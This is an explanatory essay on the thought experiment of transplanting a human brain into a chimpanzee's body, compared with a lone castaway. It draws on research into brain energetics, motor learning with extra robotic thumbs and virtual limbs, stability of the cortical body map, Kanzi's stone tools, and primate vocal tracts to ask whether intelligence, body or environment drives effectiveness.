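# A human mind in a chimpanzee's body: does effective action depend on intelligence, body or environment?

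## What do the thought experiments ask?

Two thought experiments concern how much an agent can do with intelligence alone. In the transplant case, a human brain is put into an animal's body, usually a chimpanzee's. In the castaway case, a person is naked and alone in the wild. Writers on human evolution and artificial intelligence use cases like these to argue about how much of what only humans do is due to their minds, their bodies, or the tools and knowledge they inherit.

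In this thought experiment, a surgeon moves the brain of a healthy thirty-year-old engineer into the skull of an adult chimpanzee and joins every nerve and blood vessel. The operation succeeds completely. She wakes in an African forest, within earshot of a group of wild chimpanzees. She remembers her degree, her children's names and roughly how a bow works, but she has a chimpanzee's hands, throat, teeth and gut, and no tools. She would have to find food, avoid leopards and get the group to tolerate her. How well would she do, and after a year, would her education have gained her anything that an ordinary chimpanzee lacks?

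The castaway case can use the same woman and the same forest, but this time she keeps her own body. She is alone, with no clothes, knife or matches, and she has never seen the plants and animals around her.

The transplant keeps the mind and changes the body, while the castaway case keeps both and takes away tools, companions and familiar surroundings. If both cases involve the same engineer in the same forest, they can be compared. Any difference between how she fares there in a chimpanzee's body and in her own comes from the body, and any difference between how she fares in her own body there and at home comes from the setting. The transplanted engineer differs from the chimpanzees nearby mainly in her mind, but they also grew up in the forest and have one another.

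Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, reports the philosopher Lukas Meier's objection that thought experiments tend to change many things at once, whereas a good experiment would isolate one variable. Hermida also adopts a remedy from another critic, Kathleen Wilkes, which is to specify all the relevant background conditions. Meier's objection applies to the castaway case. If the engineer dies within a week, we cannot tell from her death whether a knife, a companion or a childhood in that forest would have saved her.

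### Cognitive ability and effectiveness

People use the word "intelligence" to mean either cognitive ability or effectiveness. Cognitive ability is what a mind can learn, infer and plan, apart from the means it has to act. Effectiveness is how far an agent achieves its goals, including staying alive, in a given body and environment. By stipulation, the operation leaves the engineer's cognitive ability unchanged, but it might greatly reduce her effectiveness.

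Both uses of "intelligence" appear in *Tool use and intelligence*, a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor. Baumann published it on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to reduce future suffering. Gloor at one point used the word for the capacity to achieve goals, and wrote that cultural evolution had greatly increased intelligence in this sense. Baumann proposed keeping "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and calling the achievement of goals "power", adding that the two correlate. Magnus Vinding insisted on the same distinction in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017). He gave the example of a competent head on a body without arms or legs, which could think about escaping from a lion but could not do it.

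Whether "intelligence determines success" can be tested depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the claim is true by definition, because anything that helps an agent reach its goals counts as intelligence. Giving the castaway a machete would make her more intelligent, and breaking her ankle would make her less so. Vinding mentions good looks and a sexy voice as traits that let some people get more out of their culture than others, and on this definition both would be parts of intelligence. No failed expedition could count against the claim, and nobody could use it to predict what will happen to the engineer.

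If "intelligence" means cognitive ability, the same sentence is a factual claim and may be false. Hardly anyone would accept its strongest form, which implies that the engineer would do about as well in the chimpanzee's body as in her own, and about as well in the forest as at home. In the conversation with Baumann, Gloor takes a weaker view, that general intelligence is the most crucial factor and that differences in it matter much more in some environments than in others. This is also a factual claim, and evidence can bear on it only if intelligence is defined separately from success.

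The line between them is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Vinding counts cognitive abilities as tools, alongside hands and vocal cords. He also doubts that they form a single quantity, since a mathematical genius may be socially inept and chimpanzees outdo humans in some cognitive respects. Classing cognitive abilities as tools does little to weaken the thought experiments, because we can still imagine moving a brain and leaving the hands behind. His doubt about a single quantity is a stronger objection. The engineer's skill at calculating loads is different from the skill she would need to judge the mood of a chimpanzee group, and "human-level intelligence" is a poor guide to whether she has enough of the second.

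Effectiveness also depends on whose goals count. A chimpanzee that eats well, mates and rises in rank has presumably got most of what chimpanzees want. The engineer might do all of that and still think her life a failure, because she wanted a roof, a fire and a way home. Staying alive is the goal that a castaway, a chimpanzee and a transplanted human most plausibly share, so it is the fairest common measure. But it is a coarse measure, because an animal that only survives the year scores the same as one that also builds a hut and stores food in it.

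### Adult and newborn brains

The engineer has thirty years of learning behind her, so her mind already has a language, can count, and knows that some water is unsafe to drink. If the surgeon transplants a newborn child's brain into the chimpanzee's body instead, the mind has the human capacity to learn but has not yet learned anything. Gloor makes nearly the same distinction in the conversation with Baumann, between differences in innate cognitive algorithms and the difference they make after a lifetime of goal-directed learning and practice with tools.

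The newborn's prospects depend heavily on who raises it. A researcher who observed orangutans in the swamps of Sumatra argues in Scientific American that children learn primarily from patient adults, and that without strong social input even a potential prodigy grows up incapable. If that is right, a human brain that matures among wild chimpanzees would learn only what they can show it and, however gifted, would never learn arithmetic or a language. A contributor to the online forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* writes that being raised by chimpanzees would have left the writer just as human but with far less influence over the world. Another contributor asserts, without offering evidence, that a child without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee.

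An adult brings knowledge, but much of it is useless without the rest of her society. Someone in the same thread who has a physics degree admits to not knowing how to make bronze or stone tools, and doubts that the degree would help in working it out. The adult would also have to unlearn a lifetime of moving a human body, while a newborn would grow up in the chimpanzee's. The AI researcher François Chollet's 2017 version, a freshly created human brain in an octopus, is a newborn transplant. So neither the adult version nor the newborn version is simply easier.

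The same distinction applies to the castaway, who loses the products of her culture and the people who could teach her more, but keeps what she has already learned. A castaway is always an adult or a fairly old child, because an infant alone dies within days. She therefore arrives with a language, general knowledge and whatever her upbringing taught her about fire and shelter. Her success would not show what cognitive ability alone can achieve, because she also has this education, and she may do badly in spite of it.

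### Eight combinations

The mind and the body can each be human or chimpanzee, and the setting can be human society or the wild, which makes eight combinations. "Wild" means outside human society, without its tools or help, so a hunter-gatherer camp counts as human society. Unlike a castaway, who is alone, a chimpanzee in the wild normally has its group.

| Mind | Body | Setting | Who is in this position | Has anyone observed it? |
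|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human society | Ordinary people | Yes |
| Human | Human | Wild | Castaways | Yes |
| Human | Chimpanzee | Human society | A transplanted human living among people | No |
| Human | Chimpanzee | Wild | A transplanted human in the forest | No |
| Chimpanzee | Human | Human society | A chimpanzee's brain in a human body, among people | No |
| Chimpanzee | Human | Wild | A chimpanzee's brain in a human body, in the forest | No |
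| Chimpanzee | Chimpanzee | Human society | Apes raised in human homes | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | Chimpanzee | Wild | Wild chimpanzees | Yes |

Mind and body belong to the same species in all four observed cells and to different species in the other four. Comparing castaways with ordinary people gives some idea of how much human society helps a human, and comparing home-raised apes with wild ones gives some idea of how much it helps a chimpanzee. Together, these comparisons indicate whether society helps one species more than the other. None of them separates the effect of mind from that of body, because the two always change together.

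A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Write E(mind, body, setting) for effectiveness, with H for human, C for chimpanzee and s for any one setting. The gap between a human and a chimpanzee in that setting then splits into two steps:

E(H, H, s) − E(C, C, s) = [E(H, H, s) − E(H, C, s)] + [E(H, C, s) − E(C, C, s)]

The first bracket is what the human body adds for a human mind, and the second is what the human mind adds in a chimpanzee's body. Both contain E(H, C, s), the effectiveness of the transplanted human, which nobody can measure. One could also split the gap using a chimpanzee's brain in a human body, but nobody can measure that combination's effectiveness either, and the two splits might attribute different shares of the gap to the mind.

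The human body with a chimpanzee's brain is in the table for another reason. It tests the view that hands and a voice made the difference. If they did, a chimpanzee's mind with human hands and a human throat should achieve a lot in a house full of people willing to teach it. Anyone who thinks it would still not learn to read accepts that much depends on the mind.

The empty cells will stay empty for a long time. Live Science's *Will brain transplants ever be possible?* describes brain transplants as very far off, if they ever happen, and notes that the spinal cord recovers poorly from being cut. Hermida describes the obstacles to a somewhat easier procedure, the transplant of a whole head. Surgeons would have to keep oxygen flowing to the brain and reconnect the spinal cord, they would have no fallback if the body rejected the head, and the patient would start out paralysed from the neck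 down. Transplanting only the brain would be harder, because surgeons would also have to cut and rejoin the cranial nerves. Hermida considers these obstacles technical and finds no deep impossibility. But the argument concerns a human brain in a human body, and it does not address the problems of fitting one to a chimpanzee's body.

### Where the cases come from

The origin of the chimpanzee version is unclear, but two related thought experiments, Chollet's octopus and Vinding's limbless head, date from 2017. Gloor also mentions an example in which Vinding compares a lone human with a lone chimpanzee. On the castaway case, a contributor to the forum thread cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* describes what happened to lost European explorers. The contributor concludes that most people alive today would soon die in the environment of their remote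 ancestors unless hunter-gatherers taught them how to live there.

Several of these writers were arguing about AI, and chimpanzees came into that argument through the analogy that future AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) rejects the analogy as false in many ways, arguing that the step from a chimpanzee's understanding and technology to those of modern humans was a step from zero to one, which cannot happen twice. The analogy compares the two species as they now live, with all their differences in body and history, whereas the transplant case holds the body constant to see how much of the gap remains.

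Long before this, philosophers imagined minds changing bodies to study what makes someone the same person. In 1694, John Locke added a chapter to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in which a prince and a cobbler exchange souls. In 1963, Sydney Shoemaker used brains instead of souls, in a story that Hermida retells. Surgeons operating on two men, Brown and Robinson, put their brains back into the wrong skulls. One patient dies. The other, who has Brown's brain and Robinson's body, is called "Brownson". When he wakes, he is appalled at his appearance, gives his name as Brown, recognises Brown's wife and describes Brown's past as his own. Shoemaker concluded that we would be strongly inclined to say that Brownson is Brown, and so that psychology outweighs the body when we judge who someone is.

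That conclusion is awkward for animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024), calls it the classic challenge to the view, because it seems that we could survive a brain transplant and no animal could. The animalist Peter van Inwagen replies that the animal goes where its brain goes, since a detached brain on life support could still coordinate its own activities. Other animalists treat "we are animals" as a generalisation like "tigers have stripes", which a stripeless tiger does not refute.

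Hermida argues that transplanting the whole brain moves the person and the animal together, because the brainstem, which controls breathing and heartbeat, moves too. Transplanting only the cerebrum, the part most directly responsible for reasoning and memory, is a harder case. Hermida thinks the brainstem produces the basic feeling of being a subject, so the person would not move with the cerebrum, but concedes that this argument relies on a minority view in neuroscience. The surgeon moved the engineer's whole brain, so her case avoids this particular dispute.

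These thought experiments are about who the survivor is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists questions in the field such as "What am I?", "When did I begin?" and "What will happen to me when I die?" To the extent that Brownson settles who he is, he does so by talking, and Shoemaker's argument doesn't depend on how well Brownson can use his new body. The engineer's case is about what she can do in the forest. A philosopher could be certain that she still exists after the operation without knowing whether she will survive the week.

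## Could a human brain control a chimpanzee's body?

The thought experiment assumes that the engineer's operation succeeds, which hides several problems. The first is that her brain would not fit. The average human braincase has a volume of about 1,350 cm³, according to *From fossils to mind*, an article on human brain evolution, and a chimpanzee's has roughly 400. Even *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, averaged about 600. The surgeon would have to enlarge the chimpanzee's braincase to more than three times its volume, then alter the neck and the chewing muscles attached to the skull. A human newborn's brain would pose the same problem, since it is already about as large as an adult chimpanzee's.

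Her brain would also need a lot of food. Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, measured how much energy people and apes use in a day. Women averaged 2,190 kcal and men 2,721. Among chimpanzees and bonobos, females averaged 1,722 kcal and males 2,145. An adult human brain uses about 20% of the daily total, so the engineer's uses about 440 kcal, which is 25% of what a female ape uses in a day or 20% of what a male uses. An estimate based on neurons is higher. At about 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, a human brain with about 90 billion would need 540 kcal, or 31% of the female's daily energy use and 25% of the male's.

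Removing the chimpanzee's own brain offsets only a small part of this energy demand. BioNumbers' *Fraction of daily energy budget allocated to brain* puts the human brain's share of resting energy use at 20–25%, and a chimpanzee brain's share is less than half that. A female chimpanzee with the engineer's brain would therefore need at least 200 kcal a day more than before. Human bodies evolved to supply this extra energy. After adjusting for size and activity, Pontzer and colleagues found that people use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos do. The engineer's new body evolved to use less energy, so she would have to eat more than the chimpanzees around her or save energy elsewhere, perhaps by moving less. The brain's exact share in the wild is uncertain, because the 27 chimpanzees and eight bonobos in the sample all lived in zoos and sanctuaries, as *Chimpanzee energetics,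 ecology, and evolution* (2016) makes clear.

A surgeon today could not make the transplant work because the cut nerves would not rejoin. In 1970 the American neurosurgeon Robert White attached the head of one rhesus monkey to the body of another. The monkey woke and could see, hear and bite, but it could not move anything below the neck because its cut spinal cord did not rejoin, and it soon died. White had left the nerves of the eyes, ears and face in place, but transplanting the brain alone would mean cutting those too. If his methods were used, the engineer would wake blind, deaf and motionless, if she woke at all.

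Even if the surgeon solved all of this, they would also have to join each nerve fibre to its counterpart. The fibre that used to bend the engineer's right index finger would now have to bend the chimpanzee's right index finger. The surgeon could find a counterpart for nearly every fibre, since humans and chimpanzees have much the same bones, muscles and nerves in much the same arrangement. This matching would be impossible with an octopus, which has no counterparts for the fibres.

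### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's reply

In an essay against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, François Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the ocean. He thinks the brain would most likely fail to take control of the body and would quickly die. The blog *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017) reprints the passage.

Chollet starts from how babies learn to move. They are born with reflexes and with templates that steer their early learning, and these presuppose a human body, with hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes in a head that moves. One reflex turns the eyes against each movement of the head, so that whatever the baby is looking at stays in view. Chollet claims that human intelligence needs these presuppositions before it can begin to control a body. An octopus presumably has its own set, suited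 to eight arms and life in the sea. By this argument, a human brain in an octopus's body would have the wrong set and could not begin to control it, however well it might have reasoned later. Chollet concedes that nobody can run the experiment. He also uses the argument to support his broader claim that no intelligence is general, but he could be right about movement even if that claim is false.

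Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He accepts that the brain has inborn structure, and denies, for example, that the visual cortex is a blank slate that could easily take over an octopus's eyes. But he questions whether Chollet has shown that the structure for movement cannot change with experience. He explains the difference between inborn structure and unchangeable structure with two ways of predicting coin flips.

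One predictor gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every flip, whatever happens. The other follows Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability of heads on the next flip at

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

and it starts as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is therefore 73/100, the same as the other's. Now suppose that the coin really lands heads only 7% of the time. The fixed predictor stays at 0.73 for ever. The second falls to about 0.40 after 100 typical flips, 0.13 after 1,000 and 0.08 after 10,000. Motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles, might resemble either one. A baby's reflexes show where it starts, and both predictors start in the same place.

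The arithmetic also partly supports Chollet. After 1,000 flips, the second predictor's estimate is still almost double the true value, and an animal that cannot feed itself will not live long enough to see many flips. The first few flips are very important for the survival of an infant alone on the sea bed, and Yudkowsky himself observes, about a different coin, that specific knowledge at the start brings little advantage except in such cases.

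Yudkowsky's second argument, which would hold even if motor cortex were rigid, is that people can work out controls by thinking. He would expect people learning to steer an octopus-like robot from a console to do better by deliberate learning than motor cortex would alone, just as people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never had to do. They might even write a machine-learning program to control the arms for them. But these are educated adults, and Chollet's subject is a newborn, which cannot form a plan or understand a console. Both writers could be right about the octopus, because an infant could fail to control a body that an adult might slowly learn to use.

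### What they predict for a chimpanzee

A chimpanzee has hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that turns. It meets every requirement Chollet names, so his argument gives little reason to expect the same disaster. The remaining mismatches are mostly differences of degree, such as longer arms, shorter legs and a different balance. The largest mismatch is probably in the feet, which can grip a branch. A chimpanzee's hands and throat would prevent even a perfectly adapted mind from doing some things, but that is a separate matter.

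If the inborn templates are rigid, the engineer should get control of her limbs quickly and then stop improving. She could pick things up and walk about, but even after years of practice she would judge her reach by the length of her human arms, and she would never hold things well with her feet. If the templates work more like Laplace's rule, the clumsiness should wear off, and sooner than it would in an octopus's body, because her starting guess is closer to the truth. In terms of the coin example, her new body might be a 0.65 coin and the octopus's a 0.07 coin. On Yudkowsky's view, she could also speed this up with deliberate practice, such as picking up sticks with her toes for an hour a day.

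The nearest evidence comes from people who have gained a limb, swapped limbs or lost one.

### Extra thumbs and virtual limbs

In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (2021), Kieliba, Clode and colleagues gave people an extra robotic thumb. It straps to the little-finger side of the right hand, and the wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe pulls the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. Twenty people trained with it for five days, wearing it for about three hours a day and moving it for nearly half of that time. Eleven others wore a version that did not move.

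The trained group improved at every task, including picking up several objects with one hand. They also became better at touching the robotic thumb to each fingertip, even blindfolded, and improved more at this than the comparison group. They were not noticeably worse at building a tower of blocks with the thumb when they did sums at the same time. After the five days, they were more likely to say the thumb felt like part of their body.

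The result is less impressive beside that of the comparison group, who did the same training tasks with their ordinary five fingers and outperformed the people with six on most of them. The exceptions were tasks in which the extra thumb took over part of the grip and freed the other fingers. The wearers learned to control a new limb in five days, but for most purposes they would still have done better without it. If the same holds for the engineer, she might be able to move her new feet at will long before she had a good reason to use them instead of her hands.

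Basic control takes far less than five days. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, tested the thumb on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged from 3 to 96. Four could not wear or work it. The others had up to a minute to get used to it, then a minute to move pegs or foam shapes into a basket. About 98% succeeded, taking a median of four seconds per object. Of the 13 who failed, ten had not used the thumb at all and may have misunderstood the task.

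Children aged 11 and under did worse than older children, and the youngest of them tended to do worst. Clode and colleagues could not say whether the cause was movement, attention or something else. The pattern fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that people learn to use an unfamiliar control by thinking about it, because small children are worse at following instructions and concentrating on their toes. It doesn't support the idea that younger brains always adapt faster because they are more flexible.

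Virtual reality allows bigger changes to the body. Popular Science's *How To Master Your Third Arm* describes two experiments that Andrea Stevenson Won and her colleagues at Stanford published in 2015. In the first, 53 students popped virtual balloons by punching and kicking. Some had ordinary virtual bodies, while others moved the virtual arms with their legs and the virtual legs with their arms. Students with ordinary bodies popped nearly 300 balloons in ten minutes, and those with swapped limbs adapted within that time and popped as many. These students still preferred to hit the balloons with the virtual hands, although this meant standing on one leg and kicking.

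In the second experiment, some users had a third arm growing from the chest, which they steered by turning their wrists. Within two and a half minutes they were collecting more boxes than users with two arms. The task favoured the three-armed users because they could reach the second row of boxes from where they stood, while the two-armed users had to step forward. So the comparison shows that people can learn to use a third arm quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how skilled they become with it.

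Work on virtual bodies also bears on the role of intelligence. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, built avatars with extra limbs in the 1980s, including a lobster. Won, Bailenson and Lanier (2015) explain that two of the lobster's arms can follow the user's own, but the other six must be controlled by movements not already used for those two. When Lanier and Jeremy Bailenson, who directs the Stanford laboratory, first gave other people a virtual third hand, most failed, and only those with unusual spatial and mathematical ability could control it. Ordinary students managed in 2015, which Bailenson attributed to better motion tracking rather than intellect. Laha, Bailenson and colleagues later found that people controlled a third arm faster with one hand or the head than with both hands. In each case, people with the same kind of mind did much better or worse depending on how their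 movements were conveyed to the limb, which is why it matters so much that the surgeon joins each nerve to its counterpart.

All these people used an existing limb to control a new one. The toes that controlled the thumb were unchanged, and anyone who had difficulty could take the device off. The engineer has to relearn all her limbs at once and has no old body to return to. But her task is easier in one way, because she can close her hand just by trying to, without having to remember that pressing a toe closes a thumb.

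### Does the body map have to change?

The body map lies in a strip of cortex where different patches respond to the hand, the lips, the feet and other parts of the body. For decades many neuroscientists believed that an adult's map changes when the body changes. In monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm, the hand's patch began to respond to touches on the face. If maps change that readily, the transplant looks easy, because the engineer's map would adjust to the chimpanzee's body.

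Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, tested this in three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each patient's brain twice before the operation and several times afterwards, in one case up to five years later, and compared the patients with 16 people with both arms. In the scanner, the patients tapped their fingers one at a time and pursed their lips. After the amputation, they tried to move the fingers of their phantom hand, the missing hand they could still feel. These attempts tensed muscles in what was left of the arm and produced brain activity that imagining the movement did not.

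The maps hardly changed. The researchers trained a program to tell the fingers apart using scans from before the operation, then ran it on the patients' last scans. It identified the phantom fingers correctly 90%, 67% and 89% of the time, well above chance for all three patients. The patient with the lowest score had already had trouble moving the hand before losing it. The lips had not taken over the hand's area. Three patients is a very small sample, and the fingers were slightly less distinct on some measures than before, but 26 other people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps.

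A 2020 review, *Brain (re)organisation following amputation*, attributes the apparent change in the monkeys' maps to weak input that the hand's patch already received from elsewhere, which became visible once the main input had gone. It adds that the face produced much less activity in the hand's patch than in its own. Tamar Makin, the senior scientist on the amputation study, and the neurologist John Krakauer argue more generally against large-scale reorganisation. They think that when a brain area appears to take on a new job, the change is usually learning that draws on abilities the area already had.

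The engineer would keep a human's map, but a stable map does not prevent a person from learning new movements. The map determines which patch of cortex deals with which part of the body, while a skill involves knowing which parts to move, in what order and how hard. A pianist can learn a new piece without acquiring a new patch for any finger. People who wear the robotic thumb still move their toes with the toes' own patch, and they learn what a press of the toe will do. Kieliba and colleagues cite studies of intensive movement training in which the representation of the hand changed during the first week in areas that help to plan movements, but not in primary motor cortex. Makin's laboratory has also studied London litter pickers, who use a mechanical grabber all day. That work, described in Scientific American, suggests that the brain represents a familiar tool as a tool rather than as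 another hand.

The details of the map can still change with use. When Kieliba and colleagues scanned their trained group without the device, the activity patterns for the fingers of the right hand, but not the left, had become slightly harder to tell apart. Kieliba told Inverse that this struck her because the map survives even the loss of the hand. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* reports that a few minutes' practice with a similar device altered the signals that motor cortex sent to the hand and forearm when wearers imagined grasping something. An adult's map therefore seems to keep its overall layout while its finer patterns change.

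The engineer can mostly leave the layout as it is, because the patch of cortex that served her right hand now serves another right hand. Her feet are harder, because she has never used her toes to hold a branch, and rewiring seems unlikely to give them as much of the map as a hand has. She may also go on feeling her old proportions for a long time, as amputees go on feeling an absent arm, though her new limbs would send signals that contradict the old map. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) found that phantom pain did not depend on how far the map had changed. This counts against an older theory, which blamed phantom pain on a mismatch between a reorganised map and the original one and would suggest that her conflicting signals might hurt.

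### The engineer and the infant

If the surgery worked as stipulated, the adult would probably learn to control the chimpanzee's body. She would start with a roughly correct map, and the experiments with thumbs and avatars suggest that she could reach, grasp and get about within days or weeks. How well she would eventually climb is much less certain. The longest training experiment lasted five days, none replaced a whole body, and wild chimpanzees climb from infancy. She would also have to survive her early mistakes, since a misjudged reach ten metres up a tree could kill her. Her ability to plan, which has little to do with motor cortex, would help her foresee the danger and practise on low branches first.

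The newborn could not plan its practice, but it would have no human habits to unlearn. Its map of the body may also be more changeable, since researchers have seen remapping in children after amputation, as Schone and colleagues note. If its body satisfied Chollet's list, it would probably learn to move much as other infants do, by trying things over and over.

Food would be a bigger problem for the infant than for the adult. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* estimates that the brain takes 35–39% of a human baby's daily energy needs at birth and about 43% at its peak in childhood, and that the body grows more slowly as the brain's demand rises. A human brain would take an even larger share in a young chimpanzee. The infant would probably grow very slowly and need its mother for longer than her own offspring normally do, so its survival would depend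 largely on her. Chollet's infant has no such help, because an octopus mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch. Even if its human brain could have learned to use eight arms, it would probably have starved first.

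## What would a chimpanzee's body stop a human mind from doing?

Even if the engineer practises until she can move as well as any chimpanzee, her new body still limits what she can do. Vinding lists four things that together gave humans their advantage over other animals: upright walking, vocal cords, hands with fine motor skills, and a brain that can acquire culture. He thinks the brain gets far more credit than it deserves. The engineer has kept her human brain but lost the human form of the other three, so if he is right, she should be much worse off.

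### Hands

People can press the pad of the thumb against the pads of the fingers because the human hand is short and its thumb is long, as Almécija, Moyà-Solà and Alba (2010) explain in *Early Origin for Human-Like Precision Grasping*. A chimpanzee's fingers are long and curved, which helps it hang from branches, but its thumb is short compared with them. The engineer could hook her hand over a branch more easily, but she would find it harder to hold a needle.

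The difference matters for making stone tools. In knapping, a toolmaker holds a stone, called the core, in one hand and strikes it near the edge with a hammerstone to split off a sharp flake. The core must stay still under the blow, and whoever uses the flake must grip it firmly enough to cut. Experiments by the anatomist Mary Marzke and others suggest that early stone toolmaking relied on forceful precision grips, in which the thumb and fingers pinch an object hard. Researchers often associate these grips with a long thumb, according to *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use*.

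Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues (2021), in *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, estimated how strongly one muscle can pull the thumb towards the palm. They scanned thumb bones from five recent humans, five zoo chimpanzees and a number of fossils, and placed each thumb in the same slightly bent position on a computer. They then calculated the torque, or turning force, at the joint where the thumb meets the wrist:

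τ = r × F

Here F is the pull of the muscle, which depends on its thickness, and r is the line from the joint to the point where the muscle begins. The results for humans and chimpanzees differed clearly. The long bone at the base of the thumb is about the same length in both species, but the muscle is much thicker in humans.

Exercise might thicken the engineer's muscle, but it would probably not give her a human grip. Even when modelled with a human's muscle, *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, produced less torque than a human because of the shape of its bones. A chimpanzee's bones may limit her in the same way. The model covers only one muscle and one joint, though, and a hand can compensate for weakness in one place with strength in another.

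*Hafted technologies likely reduced stone tool-related selective pressures* notes that chimpanzees and bonobos use precision grips on tools and food, with some force. A better thumb does not make an ape a better tool user. Gorillas have longer and sturdier thumbs than chimpanzees, according to *Sticks and Stones*, but rarely use tools in the wild, while chimpanzees use many. Other animals use tools even though their bodies are less suited to it. *Protracted development of stick tool use skills extends into adulthood* gives the examples of capuchin monkeys, which crack nuts by standing up and holding the stone in both hands, and orangutans, which make and use tools with their mouths.

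### Kanzi's stone tools

In 1990 the archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick began working with the psychologists Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Duane Rumbaugh to teach bonobos to make stone tools. Bonobos are the chimpanzee's closest relatives and have similar hands. The best-known pupil was Kanzi, who had grown up in a language laboratory. Maugh reports in *Chimp Learns to Make Tools* that Toth and Schick chipped a flake from a stone while Kanzi watched, then used it to cut a cord and open a box with a treat inside. Kanzi quickly learned to do the same. When they repeated the test in a room with a hard tile floor, he instead threw the stone at the floor, which was easier, and used a sharp piece.

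Kanzi and his half-sister Panbanisha learned to flake lava, quartzite and flint, according to the Stone Age Institute's *Studies of Stone Tool Behavior*. They later used flint tools to break logs and dig up buried food as well as to cut (Roffman, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, 2012, *Stone tool production and utilization by bonobo-chimpanzees (Pan paniscus)*). Smithsonian Magazine's *Crafty Bonobo Shows Humans Aren’t the Only Stone Tool-Makers* reports that when researchers sealed food inside logs, Kanzi opened 24, while a companion who banged the logs on the ground opened two.

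Kanzi's flakes were still cruder than the oldest Oldowan flakes, which early human relatives made about 2.6 million years ago. OpenEvo's *Early stone tools* attributes the difference to the early toolmakers' better control of their hands and greater endurance. But the hand is only one possible cause. Hitting too hard or too softly can spoil the core for later blows, and *Design and development of a sensorized hammerstone for accurate force measurement* links control of the blow to both manual skill and know-how. Kanzi's thumb may have let the core slip, but he may also have chosen the wrong place to strike, or seen no reason to improve a flake that already cut the cord.

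Kanzi's case doesn't show whether his hands or his mind limited his toolmaking, because he had both an ape's hands and an ape's mind. He may have thrown stones at the floor because his hands could not strike hard enough, or because throwing was less work. A better test would be to have skilled human knappers work with the thumb strapped down, which would weaken their hands without affecting their minds.

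His results do set a minimum for what the engineer could do. Her hands are similar to a bonobo's, so she should be able to do anything with them that a bonobo can. She can therefore get a sharp edge, if only by throwing one stone at another.

That also makes it hard to attribute wild chimpanzees' lack of cutting tools to their hands. When they crack nuts with stones, a missed blow sometimes knocks off a sharp fragment, but they do not cut with it. According to *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, researchers often explain this by noting that chimpanzees' teeth meet nearly all their cutting needs. In that study, chimpanzees without experience of knapping did not take it up, although their hands could have thrown a stone.

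*Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* reports that modern people can work out the early knapping techniques without instruction, while untrained orangutans hit on only one of them. The people had human hands, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the hand from that of the mind either. But it suggests that the engineer could discover how stone breaks without a teacher, though the physics graduate in the forum thread doubted being able to do so.

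### Voice

For decades, textbooks said that apes cannot talk because their throats are the wrong shape. In *Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready* (2016), Fitch, de Boer and colleagues tested this claim on macaques, monkeys more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are. The method depends on how vowels work. The larynx makes a buzz, and the airway above it strengthens some frequencies, called formants, and weakens others. Moving the tongue, jaw and lips changes the airway's shape, which shifts the formants. Listeners tell "ee" from "ah" mainly by these frequencies.

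The researchers filmed living macaques with X-rays and traced 99 shapes that their airways took. They calculated the formants for each shape to map the range of sounds a macaque could make if its brain could control these shapes at will. The range was eight times as large as the one Philip Lieberman and his colleagues had found in 1969, using a cast of a dead monkey and some manipulation of an anaesthetised one. The researchers then chose five vowels, the most common number in human languages, as far apart as possible within this range, and human listeners could readily distinguish them. The team also synthesised a macaque's version of "Will you marry me?" (Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Talking Monkeys*, 2017).

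In *Comment on "Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready"*, Lieberman (2017) accepted that the range was larger but objected that it lacked the most useful vowels, those of "see", "do" and "ma". In an adult human, half the tongue lies flat in the mouth and half stands upright in the throat. The right angle between them allows abrupt changes in the width of the airway, which bring two formants together into a strong peak. These vowels also tolerate small errors in the position of the tongue. Lieberman cited a 1952 experiment in which listeners identified vowels spoken by 76 people. In more than 10,000 trials, they made two mistakes with the vowel of "see" and hundreds with the vowels available to a monkey. He concluded that monkeys with human brains could talk, but inarticulately.

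Fitch, de Boer and colleagues replied in *Response to Lieberman on “Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready”* (2017) that they had counted only the vocal tract shapes they saw monkeys make, so the missing vowels might be possible too. They added that one of the monkey vowels came very close to "ah", and that a language does not need any particular vowel as long as its speakers can tell its words apart. Fitch told Science News in *Monkeys have vocal tools, but not brains, to talk like humans* that a talking monkey would be no harder to understand than someone with a foreign accent.

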